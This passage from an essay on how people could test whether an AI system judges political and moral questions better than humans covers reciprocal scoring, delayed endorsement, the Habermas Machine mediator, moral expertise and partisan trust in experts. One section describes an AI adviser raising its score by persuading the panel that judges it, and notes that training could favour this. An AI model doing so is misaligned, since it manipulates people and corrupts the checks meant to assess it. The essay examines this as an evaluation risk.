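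The rule would also be a poor test of whether an AI system is superhuman, because a system more accurate than the crowd would lose points wherever its answers differed from the crowd's.

### Forecasting what other forecasters will say

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) put questions that will never have a known outcome to people who have forecast well on questions that do. They divide these forecasters into two separate teams and reward each forecaster for coming close to the other team's median forecast.

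The forecasters could all give the same lazy answer. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does careful research, they can expect to win only by doing the research too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if all the forecasters expect each other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for each of them to give.

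Karger and colleagues first tested reciprocal scoring on ten questions whose outcomes they could check within a month, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The first group could win a prize for accuracy, the second for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters, and the third by lottery. The table gives each group's median error on a scale where 0 is the lottery group's average error and lower is better.

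| Reward | Error in best estimate | Error across the full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (Brier scoring) | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Predicting the superforecasters' forecasts worked about as well as predicting the outcomes on the first measure and slightly worse on the second. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try. But it worked partly because the superforecasters were a good target. Their error on the first measure was −0.87, and people knew they were experts.

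In summer 2020, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of about a dozen top forecasters how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams had no contact with each other but ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Later research supported some of their rankings, such as their low ranking of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people, but gave less support to their choice of a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy.

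The forecasters were also too optimistic about the pandemic itself. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but just under 379,000 people died. Two teams can agree because they are both right or because they have both read the same optimistic models.

Reciprocal scoring would discourage a superhuman system from giving its most accurate answer. The forecasters estimated that a federal mask mandate would prevent about 30,000 deaths in 2020. If the true figure was 50,000 and an AI system had worked that out, it would still have earned the largest reward by answering 30,000.

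Karger and colleagues recognise that people may hold back private information, so they recommend large teams. If each of 50 forecasters has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that none of them finds it is only 0.5%. But a large team doesn't help with an insight that no human forecaster would have. A tester could instead compare the system with other AI systems, but two copies of the same model would agree almost perfectly even when both were wrong.

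*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a later paper by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, recommends supplementing ordinary accuracy scores by also scoring forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments. This is a reasonable use of reciprocal scoring, because people can base their trust in the panel on its forecasters' records on checkable questions, while reciprocal scoring motivates the panel to work hard on questions that can't be checked.

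### A society that is wrong about slavery

Evaluative questions are a harder test for these methods, because most people may be confidently wrong about them. Suppose a survey of an eighteenth-century slaveholding society had found that 95% of respondents considered slavery acceptable and 5% considered it wrong.

If 5% of respondents had called slavery wrong and respondents had predicted that only 2% would, "wrong" would have been the surprisingly popular answer, with a score of ln(0.05/0.02) = 0.92. But a few loud abolitionists might have led them to predict 8%. Then "wrong" would have scored ln(0.05/0.08) = −0.47, and the surprisingly popular answer would have been that slavery was acceptable. The two cases differ only in people's guesses about the number of abolitionists, not in the arguments against slavery.

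Reciprocal scoring would have been no better, because two teams of the society's most respected thinkers would each have predicted that the other would defend slavery, and both would have scored well. The researchers would probably also have left out enslaved people, who knew more about slavery than anyone in the survey.

Defenders can fairly reply that a majority vote would have endorsed slavery in both cases, while the surprisingly popular rule had at least some chance of finding the dissenters. They can also fairly reply that support for slavery relied partly on false beliefs about enslaved people, which methods for finding hidden factual knowledge might have helped to correct. But the rule works on state capitals because people who know the right answer usually also know that others don't. Knowing that one is in the minority doesn't distinguish an abolitionist from a crank, since both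 can know it.

On factual questions, testers can distinguish good judgment from skill at predicting opinion. A system that names Harrisburg as Pennsylvania's capital and also predicts that most people will say Philadelphia shows it can do both. Testers in the eighteenth century would have needed an answer key that almost everyone around them rejected to run the same test on slavery.

### Letting people think again

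Another approach, delayed endorsement, scores a judgment by whether people accept it after more time, information or reflection. This turns an evaluative question into a checkable one, since anyone can find out whether a panel of citizens eventually endorsed a policy.

Since panels couldn't study every question, a developer could ask a system to predict their verdicts on 1,000 policy questions, then choose 50 at random and have a panel study each one for a month. Because the system couldn't know which questions would be chosen, its accuracy on those 50 would be good evidence of its accuracy on the other 950.

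Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, already collect verdicts of this kind. Organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing papers, let them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts, and then poll them again. At a 2019 event in Texas, support among Republicans for requiring undocumented immigrants to leave the country before applying to live in it fell by about half. A system that predicted shifts like this would provide information that an ordinary opinion poll doesn't.

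That knowledge could be useful to voters who can't spend a month studying immigration, since they have some reason to care what people with similar values conclude after doing so. But the system would earn the same score for correctly predicting that a month of discussion would make a panel more prejudiced.

Organisers can also wait until the consequences of a decision are known. In March 2003, about 70% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that invading Iraq was the right decision. By 2018, only 43% did. A system that opposed the war in 2003 would have scored better as time passed. It might have foreseen how badly the war would go, or only known that long wars become unpopular.

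The history of slavery seems to support delayed endorsement, and a defender could say that the method works if people wait long enough. In 1738 the Quakers of Philadelphia disowned Benjamin Lay for his attacks on members who owned slaves. Twenty years later they decided to discipline members who bought or sold slaves, and today almost everyone agrees with Lay.

But opinion doesn't always improve with time. Someone who recommended the compulsory sterilisation of disabled people in 1900 would have found more support in 1927, when the US Supreme Court upheld it by eight votes to one. Most people now consider it an atrocity. Anyone who says that 1927 was too early to score the recommendation, and that we should use today's opinion instead, is relying on their own view of sterilisation to choose the date.

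### The AI mediator

An AI system has already beaten people at winning the endorsement of a group. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system that they named the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works with small groups, usually of five people, as follows:

1. Each member privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
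2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system uses these predictions to hold a simulated election.
4. The members rank the leading drafts and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system revises the statement, and the members rank the new versions.

To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six. They trained one member of each group as the mediator and paid that person a bonus for every statement the group preferred. This comparison left out the round of criticism. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The AI's statements were somewhat longer, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length. The human mediators weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the system is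 superhuman.

In the main experiments, discussion through the AI also brought groups closer to agreement. The gap between the shares of members on each side of an issue grew by about eight percentage points, so more of the group ended up on the same side. The gap didn't change when people only read each other's opinions. The revised statements gave minority views slightly more weight than their share of the group, so the system wasn't just repeating the majority's view.

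Tessler and colleagues then held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. Support rose from 77% to 85% for raising the minimum wage and from 39% to 51% for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country. Views on Brexit didn't change. The assembly had no expert testimony or fact-finding, and members saw each other's opinions only through the AI's group statements.

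The experiment measured how well the system could find wording that people would endorse, and the system chose that wording by predicting their preferences. The system doesn't check facts, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that if a group's opinions are ill-informed or harmful, its statement may be too. For example, a group of five slaveholders would probably have received a clear defence of slavery that reflected their minor disagreements.

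In the system's defence, its developers never claimed that it finds the right answer. They think its main promise is to make group discussion faster, fairer and possible on a larger scale. Agreement also has value of its own, because people need some of it to act together.

Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should support the human relationships that democratic participation depends on. There is also little other evidence to compare the experiment with. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Tessler and several co-authors from the experiment, notes that despite much speculation, researchers have done relatively little to measure how well language models help people deliberate.

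### When the system can influence the verdict

A system that predicts people's later opinions can improve its score by changing those opinions. Suppose it advises against a minimum wage rise and predicts that 60% of a panel will agree with it in two years, when only 46% would without its influence. Chatbots have shifted opinion on the minimum wage by about that much, 14 points, in an experiment. If the system talked to the panel just before the panel voted, it could make its prediction come true.

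The system wouldn't need to intend this. If developers rewarded it for later endorsement, training would favour whatever raised endorsement, and persuading the panel might be easier than giving better advice.

Tessler and colleagues tested for a related problem in their assembly by checking whether groups moved towards the side that the AI's statements favoured. They found no significant link, which is somewhat reassuring, but the estimate was positive and too uncertain to rule out some influence. Their system was also designed to summarise the group's opinions, while an AI political adviser would defend its own.

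Organisers could keep the panel away from the system and let rival advisers brief the panel members. They could also compare two randomly chosen panels, one that had talked to the system and one that hadn't. If both reached the same verdict, the system's conversations probably didn't produce it. This comparison would be less useful if most citizens already used the system, because members of the second panel would have read articles it helped write and talked to friends it had persuaded.

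A policy can also win support by changing the people who live under it. Children who grow up in a slaveholding society learn to see slavery as normal, so slavery might be more popular 50 years after it was introduced. An adviser who had recommended it would then score highly on delayed endorsement, even if nobody had deliberately misled anyone.

Defenders can reply that good advisers should change people's minds. A teacher who shows students why their first opinions were mistaken influences their later verdict without making it worthless. Teaching differs from manipulation partly in whether the reasons given are good. Laypeople can sometimes recognise a false promise or a threat, but if the reasons depend on facts or arguments they can't assess, they still have to decide whether to trust the teacher.

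## Whether there are moral experts and how anyone could recognise them

Philosophers call someone a moral expert if they judge what is right or good more reliably than most people do. Such people may not exist, and if they do, others may be unable to recognise them. A teacher who changes a pupil's moral opinions, for example, may know better or may only be persuasive. An AI system might likewise be a moral expert and still be unable to prove it.

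### Whether some people judge better

In the mid-twentieth century, many leading philosophers denied that they had any moral expertise. C. D. Broad wrote that telling people what they ought to do was no part of a moral philosopher's job. Peter Singer, an Australian philosopher known for his arguments about animals and global poverty, attacked this view in an article, *Moral Experts* (1972). In a later lecture, Singer (2024) called the change in moral philosophy since those years "startling".

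Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing right from wrong is mostly a matter of caring about it, so an honest man isn't an expert at anything. Singer replied that honesty is simple only until it conflicts with something else. For example, someone overpaid by a wealthy man might have to decide whether to tell him or give the money to famine relief, and people who care equally about doing right can still decide badly.

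Singer used the question of whether to eat meat to show how much work a good answer takes. A person has to find out how much animals suffer, how farmers treat them and how a vegetarian diet affects human health. They must then decide which facts matter, combine them with their moral views, and watch for whether liking meat is biasing them. Singer concluded that someone who knows the moral arguments and has plenty of time should reach a sound conclusion more often than someone without that knowledge and time.

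An AI system fits much of this description. It has read more moral philosophy than any person and can gather facts quickly. It may not care about doing right, but an adviser can give correct advice without caring. It is less clearly free of bias, since it learned from biased people and its developer may have interests of its own.

The philosopher David Archard disagrees with Singer in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts* (2011). Archard rejects four common reasons for doubting that moral philosophers are moral experts: that they disagree, that nobody can identify the experts, that morality isn't objective, and that ordinary people ignore expert advice. His own reason is that philosophers build moral theories on common-sense morality, the basic rules that ordinary people know and live by. Philosophers would reject a theory that implied betraying friends for fun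 was fine, for example, so they depend on the same moral knowledge as everyone else.

*Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts!* (Gordon, 2014) disputes this argument. One difficulty with it is that people with the same starting points can differ greatly in how well they work out the consequences. Most people in Jeremy Bentham's time agreed that suffering was bad, but Bentham saw more clearly than most that this gave them a reason to care about animals. Archard concedes that philosophers may have some limited expertise in developing a full set of moral judgments, but thinks autonomy and democracy give philosophers reasons not to want others to defer to it.

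Philosophers mostly side with Singer. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports that, of 4,087 philosophers surveyed in 96 countries, the vast majority believed that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training helps people acquire it. However, philosophers are not neutral judges of the value of their own training.

### Why outsiders can't check

Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, accepts that there could be moral experts but argues that nobody is in a position to identify them. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, sets out the argument, which McGrath published in 2008. It runs roughly as follows:

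1. To trust someone's judgment over their own, a layperson needs evidence that this person is right more often.
2. In other fields, an independent check can provide that evidence. The check must not itself be seriously disputed.
3. There is no such check for disputed moral questions.
4. Agreement among specialists can't replace the check, as it does for evolution, because moral philosophers have studied these questions thoroughly and still disagree.
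5. Laypeople therefore can't tell who the moral experts are, even if some exist.

In Pierson and Gibert's interview *Sarah McGrath*, McGrath explains why laypeople have no independent way to check moral expertise. Anyone can check a weather forecast by going outside, or an eclipse prediction by looking up on the day. A customer who knows nothing about shoemaking can tell which cobbler's shoes last. But Peter Singer judges actions by their consequences, while Christine Korsgaard follows Immanuel Kant, and they reach different answers to moral questions. To decide which of them is right, a layperson has to use their own moral judgment, which is what they wanted help with.

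The third premise may be too strong. McGrath herself calls the difference one of degree, and says unrest can be evidence of injustice in a society. This evidence is weak, because a sufficiently brutal government can prevent unrest. Everyday advice gives more feedback. If several couples follow a friend's advice about treating each other fairly and their marriages improve, the friend probably understands something about fairness. But becoming happier after following advice doesn't show that the advice was moral, since a person who is advised to abandon a sick parent and does so may also become happier.

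The philosopher Nathan King challenged McGrath with a historical case. Abolitionists had good reason to think that money from the slave trade was distorting their opponents' moral judgment. They could know this without an independent way to check who was right about slavery, because financial interests distort judgment on other subjects too. According to Sherman, McGrath accepted the example but doubted that any current moral dispute is so one-sided.

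King's example shows that laypeople can sometimes identify worse judges even if they can't identify the best ones. This could help them choose between two political advisers if one is paid by a company with a stake in the outcome. It doesn't help much when choosing between two honest, well-informed advisers who give different weights to jobs and pay.

The fourth premise could also become false. McGrath says that if moral theorists had a breakthrough and all came to agree, people might reasonably conclude that they had found the experts. Agreement among AI systems would be weaker evidence, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

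Michael Cholbi described a related difficulty in 2007, which he called the credentials problem. Non-experts need moral advice about hard cases but don't know enough to tell whether it is correct, while the experts who could tell don't need it. For example, a voter who could see that an AI system had correctly weighed lost jobs against higher pay would already know how to weigh them.

But recognising a good answer can be easier than finding one. A voter might never think to ask which minimum wage they would choose if they didn't know whether they would get a raise or lose their job, but may see at once why the question matters when someone suggests it. *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (Cholbi, 2018) argues that people who consult a moral expert want to know why an answer is right, and that the expert must be able to explain it. However, people may also find a bad explanation convincing.

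### Consistency and resistance to framing

Without an independent check, laypeople might look for other signs of good moral judgment. Consistency is the easiest to test. If an adviser says the same policy is both right and wrong, at least one of the answers is mistaken.

Consistency can't show which answer is right, though. An AI system that always chose the policy that raises total income most would be perfectly consistent, and so would one that always chose the policy that protects the most jobs. Sherman reports the philosopher David Killoren's argument that people could have put most defences of slavery into a logically consistent form. In a review of *Moral Knowledge*, Phillips (2020) describes an extreme example that McGrath uses to make a similar point. Someone who starts from the belief that morality requires occasional random killing could reason carefully from it and end up with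 a coherent set of terrible views.

A related test is whether irrelevant details, such as question order, change an adviser's answers. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that order influenced professional philosophers' moral judgments about as much as other people's. *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) gave expertise a better chance of reducing such effects, testing 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

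In one kind of question, a disease was expected to kill 800 people. Participants chose between a programme that would save 200 of them for certain and one with a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read the same options described by how many people would die. Some read a similar story about a nuclear accident.

Participants also rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar. One was to flip a switch that diverts it towards one person, and the other was to push or drop one person into its path. Participants were more likely to give both actions the same rating if they read about the switch second.

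| Group and answer | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers choosing the risky programme | 32% ("saved") | 79% ("die") |
| Non-philosophers choosing the risky programme | 43% ("saved") | 83% ("die") |
| Ethics specialists rating both boxcar actions the same | 26% (switch first) | 56% (switch second) |
| Other philosophers rating both boxcar actions the same | 42% (switch first) | 52% (switch second) |

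The effects were no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these problems or already had a stable opinion. The larger shift among ethics specialists could be due to chance. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before each question and were told to consider other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long to answer, but the effects didn't shrink. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later research has confirmed the findings on order.

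Some of the framing effect might be reasonable. "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200, which would make the safe option look better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this explanation, partly because people's answers to the second question moved towards what they would have said under the opposite wording.

The experiments don't prove that philosophers have no moral expertise. In *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status*, a partial defence of philosophers' expertise, Bach points out that chess masters often miss the right solution after seeing an unrelated problem, but still understand chess far better than beginners. But people can see who wins at chess, whereas the experiments remove one of the few signs by which outsiders might have recognised philosophers as better moral judges.

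AI systems have done badly on this test too. In 2025, Vanessa Cheung and colleagues compared several language models with 285 American adults on moral dilemmas. Most of the models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so they might advise against both doing something and not doing it. The human participants showed no such tendency. Developers could probably train a system to give the same advice however a question is worded, but they could do that equally well for a system with bad values.

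### Knowledge, conduct and later agreement

Knowing the relevant facts is a better sign, because people can test it. McGrath distinguishes pure moral deference from the impure kind, in which the adviser knows more facts. Students who accept a historian's view of which Nazi was the worst rely on the historian's knowledge of what each one did. An AI system with a good forecasting record could similarly help voters by estimating how many jobs a policy is likely to eliminate.

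A moral expert needs more than knowledge of the facts. In a later article, Singer listed five marks of a moral expert: logical reasoning, an understanding of moral concepts, knowledge of the main ethical theories, knowledge of the facts, and time to think. McGrath objects that any undergraduate who paid attention in an introductory ethics course would qualify, and that professors who meet all five conditions disagree with each other.

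Good conduct might seem a more natural sign of moral expertise, but it can mislead. McGrath argues in *Moral Knowledge* that the behaviour of decent people can be evidence about what is right. Suppose someone is 70% sure that eating meat is seriously wrong. They think a thoroughly decent person would have a 20% chance of eating meat if it were seriously wrong and a 60% chance if it weren't. If they then learn that a thoroughly decent colleague eats meat, their confidence should fall to about 44%. The same reasoning would have misled people in a slaveholding society, where many otherwise decent people owned slaves.

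Someone's conduct can also be a poor guide to their moral judgment. Pierson and Gibert mention research which found that ethicists are more likely than other people to think that everyone should give to charity, but don't give more themselves. McGrath compares them to doctors who smoke outside a hospital but still know medicine. An AI system's conduct is even harder to interpret, because it has no salary to donate and no family to care for. Whether it tells its users the truth is important evidence about its honesty, but weak evidence about how well it weighs jobs against pay.

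McGrath's most promising suggestion is to look at past disagreements. If one person has usually come to accept another's moral opinions after further thought, they have some reason to trust the other's opinion the next time the two disagree. Suppose a voter and an AI system disagree about 40 moral questions, and a year later the voter agrees with the system on 30 of them. This is a form of delayed endorsement, and it gives the voter reason to trust the system only if their later opinions are better than their earlier ones.

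The system may also have persuaded the voter. To prevent this, the voter could ask a friend to keep the system's answers sealed for the year. Agreement would then be good evidence that the system can predict what the voter will conclude from their own reflection.

People sometimes apply this test to whole schools of thought. Bentham was ahead of his time on animals and John Stuart Mill on women's rights, and both were utilitarians, who judge actions by how much they increase happiness or reduce suffering. McGrath agrees that such a record would count in utilitarianism's favour, but says people would have to compare it with the records of rival schools. They would also have to include the moral claims that later generations rejected, or the record would be selective.

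### How people rate AI moral advice

In 2024, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues asked 299 American adults to compare moral evaluations by GPT-4 with ones by university students, without saying which were which. Participants rated GPT-4's answers higher on almost every measure, including how virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy the source seemed. When they later had to guess which answers came from a computer, they were usually right, possibly because GPT-4's answers were better.

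In the first of two studies by Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025), 501 Americans rated moral explanations by an older GPT model above those by a representative sample of Americans. The second study used a stronger human competitor, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". For 50 dilemmas from the column, 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

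People seem to trust a moral adviser less when they know it is a machine rather than a human. Simon Myers and Jim Everett (2025) found this in four studies with 2,604 participants in all. Even participants who agreed with an AI adviser's decision expected to disagree with it in future more often than with a human adviser. Participants also distrusted advisers, human or AI, who gave utilitarian advice, such as sacrificing one person to save several.

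High ratings show that AI systems can write moral advice that ordinary readers find thoughtful, which is useful to someone who wants to hear considerations they had missed. But the ratings don't show that the advice is right, because Dillion and colleagues had no answer key and relied on readers to judge whether it was correct. Readers may also rate an answer more highly because it is longer, more polite, or closer to their existing opinions.

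Advice can also influence people without being reliable. Sebastian Krügel and colleagues (2023) found that an early version of ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes argued against it. They showed each of 767 Americans one of these answers. Participants' judgments moved towards the advice they had read, even if they knew it came from a chatbot. Most said they would have made the same judgment without the advice.

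### Whether deferring is wrong even to a real expert

Many philosophers think that even if people could identify a moral expert, there would still be something wrong with simply accepting what the expert says. *A plea for moral deference* notes that they have called such deference "unacceptable", "off-putting" and "fishy". In McGrath's example, a man sees nothing wrong with eating meat but becomes a vegetarian because his wife tells him it is immoral. This seems odd, but it would not seem odd if he turned left on her advice because she has a better sense of direction.

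The philosopher Alison Hills argued in 2009 that the man lacks moral understanding. He may know that eating meat is wrong, but he doesn't grasp why. Someone who understands can explain the reasons in their own words and apply them to new cases, such as whether to wear leather. Hills thinks people need this understanding to do the right thing for the right reasons, and that they can't get it just by taking someone's word. On this view, a good AI adviser should help voters see the reasons for themselves.

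In 2014, David Enoch defended deferring to others' moral judgment by pointing to the people a mistake would harm. He imagines someone who tends to support their country's wars at first and later decide they were unjustified, while a friend sees this from the start. When the next war begins, this person still finds the case for it convincing. Enoch argues that they should follow the friend's judgment, because insisting on their own would expose other people to a greater risk of serious wrong and put their own moral understanding ahead of those people's lives.

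Enoch agrees that relying on a friend in this way is less than ideal, so he and Hills disagree mainly about how much this defect matters. It seems more serious for someone who defers to an adviser on every moral question than for a voter who has a week to decide about a war. Enoch's argument depends on the voter having good evidence that the adviser is more reliable. A voter who defers to an AI system without that evidence may increase the risk to other people.

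### What depends on the nature of morality

Whether an AI system could prove itself a moral expert also depends on what makes moral claims true, if anything does. Moral realists think there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. Relativists think moral claims are true only relative to the values of a person or a culture. Constructivists such as Korsgaard think right answers follow from a correct procedure of practical reasoning, for example asking whether everyone could act on the same principle.

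| View | What a moral expert would do well | What laypeople could check |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Discover moral facts | Errors of fact and logic, and signs of bias |
| Individual relativism | Work out what follows from a person's own values | Whether that person accepts the answer after reflection |
| Cultural relativism | Apply the society's moral code | What people in the society believe |
| Constructivism | Reason correctly about what to do | Some steps of the reasoning |
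| Scepticism about moral truth | Nothing, because there are no right answers | The factual parts of the dispute |

Moral realism makes moral expertise most worth having but also hardest to demonstrate. McGrath argues in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) that if there are hidden moral facts, some people should be better than others at finding them, and relying on those people should seem no odder than relying on a geographer. Yet it does seem odd, which might be a reason to doubt realism. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* replies that it seems odd because people assume the adviser is no better placed to judge than they are. If so, proof that an AI system was better placed would make it reasonable to defer to it, but McGrath argues that nobody can supply such proof.

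An AI system could demonstrate much more if morality depends on each person's values. It could predict what a voter would conclude after a month of thought, and the voter could test the prediction by spending a month thinking. But the system might correctly tell one voter that a $15 minimum wage is right and another that it is wrong, and neither answer would settle what the state should do. Under cultural relativism, a survey could confirm the system's answers, but abolitionists in a slaveholding society would have been mistaken.

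Emotivists think that moral judgments express feelings rather than describe facts. Singer points out that C. L. Stevenson's version of the theory doesn't imply that every moral opinion is as good as any other. A feeling about a policy can rest on a false belief about its effects, and an AI system could correct that belief.

The fourth premise of the argument for superhuman political competence is that contested questions have better and worse answers. Sceptics who think there are no moral truths reject this premise, at least for purely evaluative questions. Other sceptics accept that there are moral truths but deny that anyone can know them. If so, an AI system could get the answers right only by luck. Both kinds of sceptic can still accept proof that a system is better at predicting a policy's effects.

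## How people respond to expertise that has been demonstrated

The argument's fifth premise is that people would accept a proof that an AI system judges politics best. Anderson doubted that people use good evidence even when they have it, partly because they trust experts who share their values. The best-known evidence for this comes from experiments by Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale.

### The same scientist, two conclusions

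In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman had about 1,500 American adults imagine that a friend was planning to read a book on a disputed subject, such as climate change, and wanted to know whether its author seemed a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. The author had a doctorate from one elite university, taught at another and belonged to the National Academy of Sciences. Each participant also read a randomly assigned extract that described the risk as either high or low.

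Kahan and colleagues compared hierarchical individualists, who respect rank and dislike interference with business, with egalitarian communitarians, who want more equality and more collective care for people in need. When an author wrote that climate change was real and dangerous, 88% of egalitarian communitarians considered him an expert, but only 23% of hierarchical individualists did. When he played down the danger, hierarchical individualists were more likely than egalitarian communitarians to consider him an expert.

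Some of this may have been reasonable. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that climate change isn't dangerous and 80% sure that the author is competent. A competent author reaches the right conclusion 90% of the time and an incompetent one 50% of the time. If the author concludes that climate change is dangerous, then by Bayes' rule the reader should lower their confidence that he is competent from 80% to 59%, but also raise their confidence that climate change is dangerous from 10% to 34%. Readers who downgrade the author without moving towards his conclusion are making a mistake, because if everyone did that, no expert could correct anyone. The experiment measured what people thought of the author, not how much he changed their minds, so it can't show how many made that mistake.

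### Whether better reasoning makes it worse

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk from climate change from 0 to 10. Hierarchical individualists gave it 3.15 on average and egalitarian communitarians 7.4. The gap was wider among people who knew more science and were better with numbers. This counts against the idea that people reject experts because they don't understand the evidence, and that education would therefore help.

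Kahan's explanation is that one person's opinion has no effect on the climate but can lose them their friends. A worker at an Oklahoma oil refinery who worries about global warming may find that colleagues avoid him, and so may a Boston English professor who calls it a hoax. People who reason well are better at finding arguments for what their group already believes. However, in the data behind this result, knowledge and skill accounted for only about 1% of the variation in concern within each group.

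Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, then ran an experiment with 1,111 adults. Some saw a table of results from a fictional study of gun control, like this one from *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*:

| Cities | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| With gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Without gun control | 107 | 21 |

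Many people notice that 223 is the biggest number in the table and conclude that gun control increases crime. But crime increased in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without, so the table is evidence for gun control. Swapping the column headings turns the same numbers into evidence against it. Other participants saw the same kind of table about a skin cream.

Most participants (59%) got the puzzle wrong. Among the most numerate tenth, 75% solved the skin cream version but only 57% solved the gun control version. Highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer about guns if it suited their politics, compared with 25 points for less numerate people. If this is how people treat evidence, those best able to check an AI system's record would also be the best at finding reasons to dismiss it.

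Later studies mostly contradict that conclusion. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) repeated the experiment with 2,355 Americans and five political subjects. They first checked with one of the original researchers that the sample was suitable. People were still about 9 percentage points more likely to get the answer right if it suited their side, but numerate people did better whether or not they liked the answer. On gun control, the bias was 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half, and the 2-point bias could be due to chance.

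Stagnaro and colleagues also list ten earlier attempts by other teams to reproduce the original finding. One, in Australia, succeeded, six failed, and three had mixed results. For example, *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019) found a bias among 746 Western Europeans reading data about immigration, but no greater polarisation among the highly numerate. People therefore do seem to be biased towards their own side, but skill with numbers probably doesn't make the bias worse.

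### Climate change

In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, 72% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans said human activity contributes a great deal to climate change. That 50-point gap is far larger than the 9-point bias in reading tables. Most people have never examined climate data, and their opinions probably depend much more on whom they trust.

Some people who seem to reject climate science may be rejecting the policies that come with it. In the same survey, 90% of Americans supported planting about a trillion trees to absorb carbon. In *Solution Aversion* (2014), Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay gave people a scientific statement about rising temperatures together with a proposed remedy. Among Republicans, 22% accepted the statement when the remedy was regulation, compared with 55% when it was free-market technology.

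The remedy is logically irrelevant to how fast the planet is warming. A person can accept every temperature forecast and still oppose a carbon tax because it would hurt poor drivers or give the government too much power. More people might therefore listen to an AI system if it gave forecasts and left the choice of policy to others, as the Congressional Budget Office does.

### The pandemic

Before Covid-19, the two American parties were closer on scientists than on climate change. Pew has asked people whether they have at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests:

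| Party | April 2020 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 85% | 61% | 66% |
| Democrats | 91% | 86% | 88% |

The evidence for the Covid-19 vaccines was about as strong as medical evidence gets. In a trial of the Pfizer vaccine with about 43,000 people, 162 of those who got a placebo fell ill with Covid-19, compared with 8 of those who got the vaccine. In a Pew survey in August 2021, 86% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans said they had received at least one dose of a vaccine.

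Jacob Wallace and colleagues (2023) compared deaths among registered voters in Florida and Ohio. Once all adults could get a vaccine, the excess death rate was 43% higher among Republicans than among Democrats. The researchers didn't know who had been vaccinated, so other differences in behaviour may explain part of the gap.

Partisan mistakes in reading data don't seem to explain the split. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 1,114 people read tables of data about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly in how often they read the tables correctly.

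Falling confidence in scientists can reflect disagreement about evidence or about policy. Someone who believes that COVID-19 vaccines don't prevent serious illness is rejecting strong evidence. But a parent may accept that closing schools slows the virus and still oppose closures because they think it harms children too much. That parent may disagree with a scientist about how to weigh infections against lost schooling, which no trial could settle.

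People also had some good reasons for distrust. In February 2020 the US Surgeon General told the public to stop buying masks, saying they were not effective for ordinary people. Five weeks later the government recommended face coverings for everyone. In March 2021 the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said that vaccinated people "do not carry the virus". The agency qualified the statement within days, and that summer vaccinated people were catching and spreading a new variant.

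Anyone who trusted officials less after these errors was using a track record as a layperson should. But the record was of officials' public statements, so the errors gave much less reason to doubt a randomised trial. Someone who remembers only the mistakes has a selective record, like someone who sees only a stock tipster's successes.

### When people do change their minds

Kahan's theory suggests that telling people what most scientists think could divide them further, because each side would dismiss the scientists it dislikes. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) found no such backlash among 10,527 people. Reading that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate moved people's estimates of that agreement by about half a standard deviation. The effect was larger among right-leaning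 people and those with little trust in climate scientists, whose estimates had been further off.

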